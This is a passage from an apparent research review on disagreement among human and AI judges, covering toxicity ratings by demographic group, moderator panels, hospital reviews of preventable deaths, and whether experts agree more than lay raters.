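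Judges who had the context were also 5 to 7 percentage points less likely to justify their choice by surface qualities such as style or length. People who don't know what the user needs may judge an answer by how it looks. Some of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues attribute to verbosity may therefore come from missing information, and giving judges details such as who the necklace is for could settle them.

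The remedy is to give judges the missing facts, or to have the AI system ask for them. A developer who relies on AI judges may end up discouraging such questions. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, an AI judge gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to responses that covered several readings of an underspecified request, and 6.9 to responses that asked the user to clarify.

Judges can disagree over vague criteria even when a question has only two possible answers and comes with all the facts. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) joined three philosophy graduate students in judging whether 60 AI-written counterexamples to definitions were valid. Kappa between pairs of raters ranged from 0.10 to 0.38. One definition held that to accuse is "to say someone did something wrong", and the counterexample was a mother who tells her child, "You left the milk out again." Three of the five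 raters accepted it. Another thought the mother was making an accusation, which the definition already covered. The fifth pointed out that the definition could require the mother to say that leaving the milk out is wrong, or only to mention an act that happens to be wrong.

Of the three properties, vague criteria have the most direct evidence, because Hopkins and colleagues and the study of literary excerpts changed the question but kept the same judges. The remedy is to replace "Which is better?" with narrower questions, illustrate them with worked examples, and record the scores separately. If judges agree that an image follows the request but disagree about its attractiveness, the developer can keep the disagreement as information about taste without losing the agreement on the rest. The narrower questions may leave out something that matters, as happened with the rules for television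 violence that Kraus and Kroll describe.

People can agree on how to apply a criterion even when it is hard to define. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested how well one AI model could convey about 1,200 concepts to another. They found that some, such as "comic voice", seem likely to remain hard to convey even for much larger models. Yet people showed moderate to high agreement on 76% of the concepts that gave the models trouble. Before dropping a criterion because nobody can write a good rule for it, a developer should test whether a few judges agree when they apply it.

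## Offensive tone and who is judging

Toxicity is a vague criterion, but websites remove comments for it and AI developers train chatbots to avoid it, so researchers have collected a lot of data on how people judge it. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) traces disagreement about toxicity to the text, the rule, the judge and chance, such as a misclick. The first three are similar to the sources Xu and Jurgens identify for language tasks in general. Some causes, such as slang that only some judges know, fall under two headings.

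### Three groups of judges and the same comments

Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) had different groups of people judge the same text by the same rule in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* A contractor recruited three groups of Americans aged 18 to 35: people who identify as African American, people who identify as LGBTQ, and a control group who identify as neither. All passed the same screening test. Five people from each group rated each of 25,500 comments from news sites. The table gives the share of comments on which a group's average rating differed from the control group's by at least one point.

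| Question | African American and control | LGBTQ and control |
|---|---|---|
| Is it toxic? | 12.4% | 12.5% |
| Is it an insult? | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| Does it attack someone's identity? | 5.7% | 6.2% |
| Does it contain profanity? | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Is it a threat? | 0.5% | 0.4% |

The instructions described a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and likely to make people leave a discussion. A judge applying that description has to weigh three adjectives and guess how strangers would react, whereas a judge checking for profanity only has to look for swear words. The table therefore seems to show that only narrow criteria produce agreement.

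This is only partly right. Toxicity had a four-point scale and the other questions had three points, so a one-point gap was easier to reach on toxicity. That doesn't explain why the groups differed ten times as often on insults as on profanity, since those two questions shared a scale. Base rates are a bigger problem. Threats are presumably rare in news comments, and if nearly everyone answers "no" to nearly every comment, the averages can't differ much. Measured by odds, the control group differed most from the other groups on threats. Its odds of calling a comment a threat were 18% lower than the LGBTQ group's and 29% lower than the African American group's, while for toxicity the gaps were 4% and 1%. The narrow question may have left fewer comments to disagree about without making people agree on what a threat is.

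Comments that mention an identity seem to be more contested, but the difference comes mainly from the comments on which the toxicity averages matched exactly. About 50% of those mentioned an identity, compared with 71% of the comments on which the averages differed by at least a point. The researchers chose two-thirds of the sample because it mentioned one of the two groups, so 71% is close to what a random draw from the sample would give. The exact matches mentioned identities less often, perhaps because many of them are too bland for anyone to object to.

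Some of the differences between groups are also due to chance, because five people are a small sample. Suppose each judge is equally likely to call a comment toxic or not toxic, two answers that are two points apart on the scale. Two sets of five judges from the same group would then differ by at least a point 11% of the time. If only a fifth of judges found the comment toxic, the figure would be 4%. Chance could therefore account for a good part of the 12% figure, though probably not all of it, since most comments didn't divide judges so evenly. The study doesn't compare two sets of judges from the same group, which would have shown how much of the difference was due to chance.

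The differences ran in both directions. One writer predicted that a man who had shot two police officers would be called mentally ill and not a terrorist, because he was white. All five control judges found this toxic, and none of the African American judges did. Another writer remarked that a news story had left out that the killer was black and the victims were white, and added "Jus' sayin'." All five African American judges found this toxic, and none of the control judges did. People who often hear such insinuations may recognise them faster, but these examples are weak evidence of that. They come from the 100 largest differences, and chance alone would split the two groups completely on about one in every 500 comments that each judge was equally likely to call toxic or not.

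A developer's choice of raters can also change how well the trained model performs. Goyal and colleagues trained a separate model on each group's ratings. The model trained on the LGBTQ group's ratings did best of the three on a hate speech test, with an AUC of 0.79, against 0.75 for the control group's model and 0.71 for the African American group's. It did worst on ordinary news comments, with 0.87 against 0.90 and 0.91 for the other two.

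### Sarcasm, slurs and missing conversations

Sarcasm divides judges because the literal words and the writer's point have different targets. One comment in Goyal's data says that Jesus told us to love our neighbour, unless the neighbour is gay. Four of the five control judges called it toxic, and none of the LGBTQ judges did. Someone who takes the comment literally sees an attack on gay people, while someone who recognizes the sarcasm sees a criticism of Christians who reject them.

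Reclaimed slurs are words that members of a group use among themselves, often affectionately, but that outsiders use as insults. A judge usually sees the word without knowing who wrote it or to whom. One judge may recognise banter where another sees only the slur, and a hurried judge may mark any comment that contains such a word. Automatic systems make the same mistake. Goyal and colleagues cite earlier research in which Perspective, a widely used toxicity scorer, was more likely to flag harmless tweets by drag queens than tweets by known white supremacists. Judges also disagree about ordinary swearing. A tweet predicting that the second wave of covid is "about to be a bitch" insults nobody, but some people find the word offensive in any context.

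Judges who see a comment without the rest of its conversation have to guess the context. "U r going to jail" could be a threat, a joke between friends or a remark about a crime. Someone who repeats a slur to condemn it may look like someone using it. Showing judges the whole thread would often make the writer's meaning clear. They would still need a rule for whether a quoted slur counts as toxic, and they may still disagree about whether swearing is offensive in itself.

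In *Why Don't You Do It Right?* (2023), Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues tried to measure how common such causes are. They took 2,574 tweets about covid, American elections and Black Lives Matter for which five crowdworkers had disagreed about whether the tweet was offensive. A linguist read each tweet and recorded the most likely reason for the disagreement.

| Most likely reason | 3–2 splits | 4–1 splits | Share of all tweets |
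|---|---|---|---|
| Subjectivity | 996 | 703 | 66% |
| Ambiguity, including sarcasm | 302 | 201 | 20% |
| Missing information | 218 | 142 | 14% |
| Sloppiness | 2 | 10 | 0.5% |

This is weaker support than it first appears for the view that disagreement about tone reflects the judges' values, because the linguist knew nothing about the judges and had to infer their subjectivity from the tweet. The main sign of personal bias was a divisive topic, and the researchers had drawn every tweet from three divisive topics. Xu and Jurgens point out that this method treats the judge's identity as a property of the text. For example, the linguist attributed disagreement over "U r going to jail" to subjectivity because people differ in how sensitive they are to threats, but the missing thread might have resolved the disagreement.

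About 40% of the tweets had more than one likely cause of disagreement, and the table counts only the first. Subjectivity most often appeared together with missing information, so context might resolve more of these disagreements than the 14% suggests. A second linguist who classified 200 of the tweets agreed with the first only moderately (kappa 0.59).

The figure for sloppiness is almost certainly too low. The original researchers removed some careless labels by screening out careless workers, but a linguist can identify the rest only when they are absurd, such as "offensive" for a tweet about art across the world. A careless label on a borderline tweet looks like an opinion. Judges' answers also vary by chance. In Abercrombie and colleagues' study of four language tasks, people contradicted themselves about a quarter of the time.

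Like the researchers who studied the contested chatbot answers, Sandri and colleagues classified only tweets that had divided the judges. Subjectivity accounts for 66% of the 3–2 splits and 67% of the 4–1 splits, so it doesn't distinguish strongly contested tweets from mildly contested ones. It might be just as common in political tweets on which everyone agreed.

### Whether a judge's background predicts the verdict

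Researchers disagree about whether knowing a judge's race, gender or age helps to predict the verdict. It should help if judges disagree because their values differ, and if values differ between social groups.

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, analysed four collections of ratings of toxic or hateful language and found that the judges' gender and race consistently helped explain polarised ratings. The differences grew as the groups moved further apart, for example from moderately religious judges to very religious and irreligious ones. But Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, found that demographic information didn't significantly improve predictions of individual judges' toxicity labels. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member.

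A larger test explains why some earlier results looked more promising. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, trained a language model on about 147,000 ratings of offensiveness, politeness, safety, intimacy and sentiment from 2,614 people. When the model also received each judge's age, gender, race and education, it became better at predicting how those same people would rate new texts. It improved much more when it received a number identifying the judge. The background information added almost nothing for people whose ratings the model had never seen. Most of the gain from that information had come from judges whose combination of traits was unique in the test, so the model was apparently using the combination to identify individual judges.

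The other well-known negative result covers only gender and provides little evidence about toxicity. *Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender Across NLP Tasks* (Biester, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) tested for gender differences across several language benchmarks. Xu and Jurgens cite it as evidence that demographics don't consistently explain ratings in less socially charged tasks, such as judging whether two words are similar.

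Separating predictions about individuals from predictions about groups resolves most of the conflict. Suppose that 55% of younger judges and 45% of older judges find a comment offensive. Knowing a judge's age lets a developer guess the verdict correctly 55% of the time instead of 50%. Two judges of similar age agree 50.5% of the time, and two of different ages agree 49.5% of the time. Age hardly seems to matter here, since it explains only 1% of the variation in verdicts. But a survey of a thousand people in each age group would clearly show the ten-point difference.

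Real data look much like this. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, examined three collections and found that no single trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation among judges of the same item. Judges from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than judges from different groups. Effects this small for individuals can still mean a large difference between groups. If two groups are the same size and judges overall are evenly split on whether a comment is offensive, 6.2% of the variation corresponds to a gap of about 25 percentage points in how often each group calls it offensive.

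Wang and colleagues also gave language models the judges' backgrounds. Predictions of individual verdicts hardly improved, and got slightly worse in models trained for the task. Estimates of the share of all judges who would be offended became clearly more accurate, but some of that gain may have little to do with demographics. A model that sees only the comment probably gives the same yes-or-no answer for nearly every judge, so its estimate is near 0% or 100%. Varying the background produces a mix of answers, which will often be closer to the true share even if the model attributes the answers to the wrong people.

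Background information may also help only on some comments. In *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, Cai and Zafarani (2026) split a hate speech dataset into training and test sets at random 1,400 times. Demographics tended to help most when judges had mostly agreed on the training comments but disagreed on the test comments. That makes sense, because judges of any background are likely to give the same answer on a plainly hateful comment. After the researchers removed the label "unclear", disagreement on the test comments no longer affected how much demographics helped. A form that offers only "hateful" and "not hateful" may therefore hide the comments on which groups differ.

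Other facts about a judge can be more informative than demographics. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites earlier work in which judges' moral values and rating behaviour predicted safety labels better than demographics did, but notes that this information costs more to collect. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, found that asking judges about their experiences online largely removes the need for demographic data. The effect of a judge's traits can also depend on the content. In *PluriHarms* (2026), people's race, sexual orientation and political affiliation each slightly changed how much weight they gave to harm to children.

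A developer who wants to know whether a type of comment offends a particular group should therefore ask many of its members and average their answers. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos estimate that linking polarised ratings to groups takes up to 20 judges per comment, but many datasets have only three to five. A sample of one person's earlier ratings predicts how that person will rate a new comment much better than a demographic profile does.

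### Moderators who share a rule

Crowdworkers often have to decide for themselves what "toxic" means. The survey *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing* describes how Röttger and colleagues distinguish descriptive labelling, which asks judges for their own views, from prescriptive labelling, which asks them to apply a stated policy. Volunteer moderators on Reddit do something close to prescriptive labelling. They usually write their community's rules together, know its habits and consult each other about hard cases. If vague rules and unfamiliar material caused most of the disagreement among crowdworkers, moderators should disagree much less.

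*Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) identifies only two studies that directly measured how often moderators disagree, each on a large discussion forum. In one, pairs of moderators disagreed on 23% of 222 comments (kappa 0.46), and in the other on 13% of 134. Moderators' verdicts in the studies also differed from what had actually happened to the comments 26% to 28% of the time. Moderators evidently can disagree even when they share a rule, and interviews with them suggest two reasons. Hard cases sometimes reveal that members of a team understand a rule differently, and sometimes that they hold different values.

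On Reddit, one moderator usually decides each case, so nobody notices when a colleague would have decided differently. Sending every case to a panel would expose these disagreements but multiply the work. The Venire system learns from a team's past decisions how each moderator tends to vote, then recommends a panel when it predicts that the moderators will disagree. In one version, a comment under panel review stays in the queue until a set number of moderators have voted, and nobody sees how the others voted before voting themselves.

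Koshy and colleagues tested the predictions in simulations. On a large public collection of toxicity ratings, sending a third of the cases to panels made decisions nearly as consistent as sending all of them. They then had crowdworkers apply a real rule from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. The system had to send 60% of those cases to panels to get a similar result, though it still did much better than choosing cases at random. This second collection was smaller, so the model had less training data. But the model predicted controversial cases about as well as a human rater did, so some of the disagreement may be hard for anyone to foresee.

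Both simulations used crowdworkers' labels, so the savings for a real team could be larger or smaller. They also measured consistency, which is higher when the outcome depends less on which moderator handles the case. A consistent panel can still miss an insinuation because the only member who recognises it is outvoted.

In a further study, moderators from other communities used Venire on real cases from r/ChangeMyView and talked through their decisions. They found its recommendations helpful for deciding when to ask for a panel. Moderators interviewed earlier thought Venire could also help train newcomers, who could handle straightforward cases with more confidence and leave controversial ones to the team.

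## Judgments about what would have happened otherwise

Some judgments depend on events that never happened, so overseers who disagree can't examine them together, as moderators can reread a disputed comment. Rhee, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Prevalence, Underlying Causes, and Preventability of Sepsis-Associated Mortality*, describe an elderly patient who came to hospital with a bowel tumour and a contained perforation. The surgeons planned to operate the next morning, but the patient got worse overnight and died after an emergency operation. The record shows what the scan found and how long the patient waited, but not whether immediate surgery would have saved someone who also had advanced cancer.

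Judges get no feedback on counterfactual questions, which ask what would have happened if something had been different. Unlike a forecaster who predicts rain too often, who finds out and can adjust, a doctor who too readily concludes that better care would have saved a patient never learns of the error. The habit can therefore last a whole career, and two doctors with opposite habits have no reason to converge.

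Disputes are also harder to settle. When retina specialists disagreed about an image, one could point to the bulge that another had missed, but reviewers of a death have no comparable evidence. Suppose a trial showed that faster surgery saves 10 in every 100 such patients. Two reviewers who trust the trial should both put the chance that faster surgery would have saved this patient near 10%, but they can't tell whether the patient would have been one of the ten. They may also disagree about how closely the patient resembled the people in the trial. Dlugos and colleagues call such judgments unverifiable.

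If this argument is right, judges should agree less on counterfactual questions than on factual questions about the same material. Hospital reviews offer a test, because the same doctors often answer both kinds of question.

### Whether care did harm, and whether it had to

In *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible* (Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues, 2018), a Dutch hospital's review committee re-examined the records of 50 patients who had died, without access to its earlier verdicts. One specialist studied each record and presented it to the committee, which decided whether an adverse event had occurred, meaning that care, or a lack of it, had caused unintended disability or death. If so, the committee also decided whether the event was potentially preventable.

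For 19 of the records, a different specialist did the second review. Kappa between the two rounds was 0.66 for whether an adverse event had occurred and 0.03 for whether it was preventable. For the other 31, the same specialist did both reviews, and the kappas were 0.61 and 0.64. Judgments of preventability therefore seemed to depend heavily on who reviewed the record.

The samples are very small, though. The 95% interval around the 0.03 runs from 0 to 0.55, and the one around the 0.66 runs from 0.30 to 1. Preventability verdicts can be compared only when both rounds find an event. The published percentages imply that the 19 records yielded 11 such events, with matching verdicts on five. If a single verdict had been different, kappa could have been 0.25.

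When the same specialist saw a record twice, the figures imply that the verdicts matched on 10 of 12 events. The paper prints 57% agreement, which must be a mistake, because kappa can't be higher than the percentage agreement. The committee contradicted itself on 55% of events when a different specialist saw the record the second time, and on 17% when the same specialist did. A gap that large would arise by chance about 9% of the time. Some of the disagreement may also reflect a change in the committee's standards, since seven of the eight changed verdicts went from preventable to not preventable.

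The first question also involves a judgment about what would have happened otherwise. *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating* (Forster, Taljaard and colleagues, 2012) defines an adverse event as a poor outcome caused by medical care. A reviewer who decides that a drug caused a bleed is also deciding that the patient probably wouldn't have bled without it. Klein and colleagues are therefore comparing two questions that both involve a counterfactual, one of which is usually easier.

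Other studies differ on whether there is less agreement about preventability. *Estimating the incidence of adverse events in Portuguese hospitals* found less, but a Canadian study in *The incidence and nature of in-hospital adverse events*, a review by de Vries, Ramrattan and colleagues (2008), found more.

| Kappa between reviews | Did care cause harm? | Was it preventable? |
|---|---|---|
| Klein and colleagues, different specialist | 0.66 | 0.03 |
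| Klein and colleagues, same specialist | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Portuguese hospitals | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Canadian hospitals, in de Vries and colleagues | 0.45 | 0.69 |

The Canadian reviewers may have taken "preventable" to mean "due to an error", which they could check against normal practice without estimating what would have happened otherwise. Agreement about whether harm occurred can also be poor. In *Adverse Drug Events in Older Hospitalized Patients*, kappa was 0.24 for whether a drug had harmed the patient.

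Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2019) reviewed 23 studies and found kappas from 0.10 to 0.50 for judgments about deaths and from 0.21 to 0.76 for judgments about adverse events. Agreement seems to be generally lower for deaths, but the ranges overlap a good deal, and the contrast looks much weaker than the one between 0.66 and 0.03.

### How preventable a death was

A yes-or-no question may exaggerate disagreement. Two reviewers who put a patient's chance of survival with better care at 45% and 55% nearly agree, but they give opposite answers when asked whether better care would probably have saved the patient. Asking them for a percentage instead shows how close their judgments are.

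*The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital* (Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues, 2017) examined all 480 deaths over three months at a Canadian hospital. Thirteen doctors read case summaries that left out any judgment about the care. Each death received ratings from four of the 13 doctors, on a scale from 0 (not preventable) to 100 (completely preventable). The intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single reviewer was 0.14, so differences between the deaths accounted for only about a seventh of the variation in the ratings.

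The paper gives a much higher reliability, 0.68, for the average of four reviewers, but this doesn't follow from 0.14. The standard formula for the average of k reviewers is:

reliability of the average = k × single-reviewer ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × single-reviewer ICC)

With four reviewers and an ICC of 0.14, the formula gives 0.56 / 1.42, or about 0.39. Kobewka and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. The formula does give 0.68 for thirteen reviewers, the number who took part, so they may have entered thirteen instead of four. Readers who plan to use four reviewers per case should expect a value closer to 0.39.

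The doctors gave a rating of 0 in 80% of cases, and an ICC is bound to be low when most items are nearly alike, so the low ICC doesn't have to mean that they were guessing. Still, they often disagreed about the deaths that mattered most, the roughly 8% that a statistical model classed as "possibly preventable". Even for those deaths, a reviewer had a 50% chance of giving a rating in the bottom quarter of the scale.

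Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2016), in *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals*, tested whether the rating scale affects reliability. Reviewers answered on a five-point scale from "definitely yes" to "definitely not" and also gave a percentage. For 191 British deaths, the reliability of a single review was 0.27 on both scales. For 111 US deaths, it was 0.23 on the five-point scale and 0.22 for percentages. Much of the disagreement therefore can't be explained by reviewers who nearly agreed but fell on opposite sides of a cutoff. Differences in reviewers' general strictness accounted for only 7% to 17% of the variation. Most of the rest came from reviewers reacting differently to the same record or from individual reviewers being inconsistent, but the study couldn't separate the two.

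Reliability was higher where reviewers judged more deaths preventable. The average rating was 17.5% in the British data, 12.4% in the US data and 5.7% in the Canadian data, and the single-review reliabilities for percentages were 0.27, 0.22 and 0.14 respectively. The studies differ in many other ways, but we would expect this order if the ICC falls when fewer deaths are preventable.

The US deaths had already appeared in a 2001 paper by Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer, subtitled "preventability is in the eye of the reviewer", so the two results aren't independent. According to California Healthline's *JAMA Study Refutes IOM Report Estimates of Medical Errors*, the doctors in that study thought optimal care could have prevented 22.7% of the deaths, and rated 6% as probably or definitely preventable. But the doctors didn't all agree.

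Such disagreement inflates counts of rare events. Suppose 10 of 1,000 deaths are preventable and a reviewer wrongly flags 5% of the others. The reviewer will flag about 50 deaths by mistake and at most 10 correctly. In the British and US data, about 9% of individual ratings were "probably" or "definitely" preventable. After Manaseki-Holland and colleagues removed the estimated effects of reviewer differences and inconsistency, less than 1% of deaths remained in those categories.

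### Whether "preventable" is only a vague word

Klein and colleagues favour a simpler explanation for the disagreement, which is that the reviewers had no clear definition of "preventable". Their committee defined it only loosely, counting an event as preventable if, in retrospect, certain measures could have prevented it. *How many deaths are due to medical error?* similarly criticises the early US studies behind a famous estimate of up to 98,000 preventable deaths for not defining preventable adverse events at all.

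Whether a reviewer calls a death preventable depends partly on what care the reviewer assumes was possible. Suppose a patient dies because no surgeon was available. Rhee and colleagues told their reviewers to call such a death preventable, because reviewers were to assume that the hospital could provide everything in the treatment guidelines. In *Causes of Death Among Stillbirths and Children Aged <5 Years*, which covers seven countries in Africa and South Asia, panels instead considered the services actually available in the facility and community. Two reviewers could agree on every fact and probability in a case and still give opposite verdicts because they assumed different care was possible.

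But Kobewka and colleagues did define the term, and their reviewers estimated the probability that the patient would have survived until discharge if doctors had provided care that a group of peers would accept as standard. This definition leaves some room for interpretation, though much less than the Dutch one, yet the single-reviewer ICC was only 0.14. The US reviewers in the comparison of scales had practised on sample records until their remaining differences were mostly matters of opinion rather than misunderstandings of the form.

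Rhee and colleagues come closest to a direct test. At each of three sites, two reviewers independently read the same 30 records. They judged whether sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, had caused the death, and rated how preventable the death was on a six-point scale. They then discussed their differences. At the two sites with low agreement on either question, the reviewers received more training and reviewed another 15 records. The table gives their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha.

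| Site | Sepsis caused the death | Death was preventable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| 2, before and after retraining | 0.32, then 1.0 | 0.52, then 0.66 |
| 3, before and after retraining | 0.93, then 1.0 | 0.34, then 0.53 |

Agreement on preventability improved, so some of the original disagreement probably came from unclear standards. But after the same training, reviewers agreed perfectly on the cause of death and still disagreed considerably about preventability, which suggests that unclear standards weren't the whole explanation. This evidence isn't conclusive, because 15 records are very few and six possible ratings leave more room to differ than a yes or no. The cause of death is also a causal question, so reviewers can evidently agree on some causal questions when the rules are clear.

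Trauma reviews also suggest that judging what would have happened otherwise is itself a source of disagreement. Chiara, Cimbanassi and colleagues (2006) report in *Preventable trauma deaths* that doctors on review panels generally agreed about what was wrong with the care, such as a delayed operation, but disagreed about how much it had contributed to the death. In *Trauma-related preventable death*, five experts reviewed 36 deaths in Amsterdam and agreed more on whether the injuries were survivable (kappa 0.474) than on whether the death was preventable (0.298). Judging survivability also involves asking what could have happened otherwise, but it doesn't require judging colleagues' work.

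The best evidence against blaming disagreement on counterfactual questions comes from *Methods for evaluating adverse drug event preventability in emergency department patients* (Woo, Cragg and colleagues, 2018). A pharmacist and a physician independently rated whether 1,356 harmful drug events were preventable, using three methods. In the first, they judged whether best practice would have avoided the event. In the second, they looked for errors and neglected risk factors. In the third, they answered a checklist of narrower questions, such as whether the dose was wrong for the patient's age or weight, and their answers automatically determined the verdict. Agreement was similar for all three methods, with kappas of 0.53, 0.55 and 0.55 respectively.

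The checklist should have helped whether the trouble lay mainly in imagining another outcome, which most of its questions don't require, or in a vague definition. The same reviewers used all three methods, so perhaps they carried their opinion of each event from one to the next. They also found the checklist too rigid. For example, it required them to rate an event "definitely preventable" if a patient's blood test showed a toxic drug level, even when an unpredictable illness might have been responsible.

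Manaseki-Holland and colleagues recommend asking reviewers how good the care was, instead of whether the patient died because of it. The record contains evidence about the quality of care, so reviewers who disagree can check it. But agreement may not improve much, because earlier studies of expert ratings of care quality found similarly low reliability, as Manaseki-Holland and colleagues also note.

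### An experiment that would separate the explanations

None of these studies varied the clarity of the question independently of whether it asked what would have happened otherwise. An experiment could do so by randomly assigning reviewers to one of four questions about the same sepsis deaths.

| | Loose wording | Precise wording |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Were antibiotics late? | Did antibiotics start more than three hours after organ failure began? |
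| Counterfactual | Was the death preventable? | Would the patient have left hospital alive if antibiotics had started within three hours and nothing else had changed? |

If vague wording causes the disagreement, agreement should be similar on the two precise questions. If the counterfactual causes it, agreement should still be lower on the precise counterfactual question than on the other. The researchers would need to choose records for which "yes" is about equally common for every question, because different base rates alone could change kappa. They should also have some reviewers repeat the task months later, to separate lasting differences of opinion from reviewers' own inconsistency.

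Even high agreement wouldn't show that the reviewers were right. They know that the patient died, and Manaseki-Holland and colleagues cite evidence that doctors judge care more harshly after a bad outcome. A bias that all reviewers share can increase their agreement while making their estimates worse. In *A framework to assess patient-reported adverse outcomes arising during hospitalization*, kappas for what had caused patients' problems rose from 0.14–0.33 to 0.62–0.76 after reviewers rated cases again, but that rise doesn't show that the second ratings were more accurate.

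### The harm an AI answer would cause

Overseers of AI systems face similar questions, such as whether a medical answer would have led someone to delay going to hospital, or whether a set of instructions would have helped an attacker do something that an ordinary web search wouldn't. Goyal and colleagues' toxicity judges also had to guess at an unseen outcome, but the data don't show how much they disagreed about that outcome and how much about what is rude.

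There is little direct evidence on how unobserved outcomes affect judgments of AI answers, and the hospital studies are an imperfect substitute. Their reviewers knew what happened to the patient and had to imagine one alternative. Someone judging an AI answer often doesn't know whether anyone followed it, so they have to imagine what happened both with the answer and without it. That could increase disagreement, but it would remove the bias that comes from knowing someone died.

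Software would be a good place to test whether missing feedback contributes to disagreement, because developers can often try the rejected answer too. Judges could predict whether an answer they rejected would have fixed a bug, and a developer could then apply it to a copy of the same program and run the tests. If judges who see the results come to agree more on new cases than judges who don't, missing feedback is part of the problem.

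With medical advice, nobody can rerun the patient's decision, but the developer can ask judges a narrower question that they can answer from the text, such as whether an answer to someone with chest pain includes advice to call an ambulance. This check doesn't measure how many people the answer would have harmed, and an answer can pass it and still be dangerous for some other reason.

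## Whether experts agree more than lay judges

Developers hire doctors to grade medical answers and lawyers to grade legal ones, because most people can't tell whether a drug dose is safe or a contract clause is valid. Whether tasks that need expertise divide judges more than other tasks do is a separate question from whether hiring experts reduces the disagreement.

Suppose an AI answer recommends a dangerous dose in a calm, confident tone. Lay judges may all approve it, because they can assess only the tone. Some doctors will notice the dose and others will overlook it, so doctors will disagree more than lay judges, even though they judge better. If every doctor checked the dose, they would agree.

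Accuracy limits how much experts can disagree. Two doctors who each judge about 90% of yes-or-no items correctly can disagree on at most 20% of them. If each were correct on only about 60%, they could disagree on as many as 80%.

### Where experience produces skill

Researchers have reached conflicting conclusions about how well experts perform. *Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992) traces the conflict to the jobs they studied. Decision researchers had mostly studied people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive researchers had mostly studied people who work on static problems, such as physicists. The paper lists the features of tasks on which experts tend to do well or badly.

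| Experts tend to do well | Experts tend to do badly |
|---|---|
| The material stays the same | The material changes |
| The decision concerns things | The decision concerns behaviour |
| Outcomes are fairly predictable | Outcomes are hard to predict |
| Similar tasks recur | Each task is unique |
| Experts get feedback | Experts get no feedback |
| Objective analysis is possible | Only subjective analysis is possible |
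| The problem splits into parts | The problem doesn't split into parts |

The full list also includes whether experts agree about the material. Their agreement may help predict how well they perform, but it can't explain why they agree.

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) gives two conditions for trustworthy expert intuition. The situation must contain cues that reliably indicate what is going on, and people must be able to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nursing premature infants can meet both conditions. Some nurses recognised dangerous infections before the blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Long-term political forecasting doesn't meet the first condition, and in a 15-year study experts did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers.

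Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century doctor who seemed good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands in between, he infected them and made his predictions come true.

Experts in the same profession can be good at some tasks and poor at others. Shanteau's review found that livestock judges and accountants performed well and that stockbrokers and psychiatrists performed poorly, but doctors, nurses and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid invoices and much worse at spotting fraud. Similarly, doctors who have learned from thousands of patients may be less skilled at grading AI answers, because usually nobody tells them whether their grades were right.

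These conditions are a better guide to whether experts are right than to whether they agree. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* cites studies in which the correlation between experts was 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. Medicine probably offers more reliable cues than sport, yet the sports forecasters agreed more, perhaps because they all rely on the same statistics and so make the same mistakes.

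### Doctors and the same patient

Experts in the same field can agree much more on some cases than on others. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* cites a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists reached 75.3% concordance overall but only 48% for atypia (abnormal but non-cancerous cells). When they diagnosed atypia cases a second time, they matched their own earlier diagnosis just 53% of the time. The two atypia figures are only roughly comparable, because the 48% measures agreement with an expert panel's diagnosis. Still, much of the disagreement about atypia may come from individual pathologists answering differently on different days rather than from lasting differences between them.

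Psychiatrists also agree poorly on some diagnoses. In field trials of the DSM-5, the manual that American psychiatrists use, kappa for major depression was 0.28. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, report that kappa in these trials ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis. Some of that range may reflect how common each disorder was among the patients. Even so, agreement varies too much between diagnoses for a general statement about psychiatrists to help anyone decide which judgments to trust.

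In *Skill-guided agentic reasoning enables longitudinal synthesis of myeloma records at expert-level concordance* (Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues, 2026), four cancer specialists answered 500 questions about 100 patients with myeloma, a blood cancer, at a Munich hospital. Two specialists worked independently on each patient. The same specialists answered easier and harder questions, grouped into three levels. Level 1 questions needed one record, such as whether the patient was currently taking a certain drug. Level 2 questions needed several records, such as how well a past treatment had worked. Level 3 questions applied a set of criteria to the whole history, such as whether the patient was eligible for a particular cell therapy. Two of the specialists also answered 100 questions about intensive-care patients from MIMIC-IV, an American database.

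| Level | Munich: agreement | Munich: chance | Munich: kappa | MIMIC-IV: agreement | MIMIC-IV: chance | MIMIC-IV: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.3% | 46% | 0.69 | 75.0% | 62% | 0.34 |
| 2 | 74.6% | 37% | 0.60 | 81.2% | 28% | 0.74 |
| 3 | 61.4% | 10% | 0.57 | 78.6% | 21% | 0.73 |

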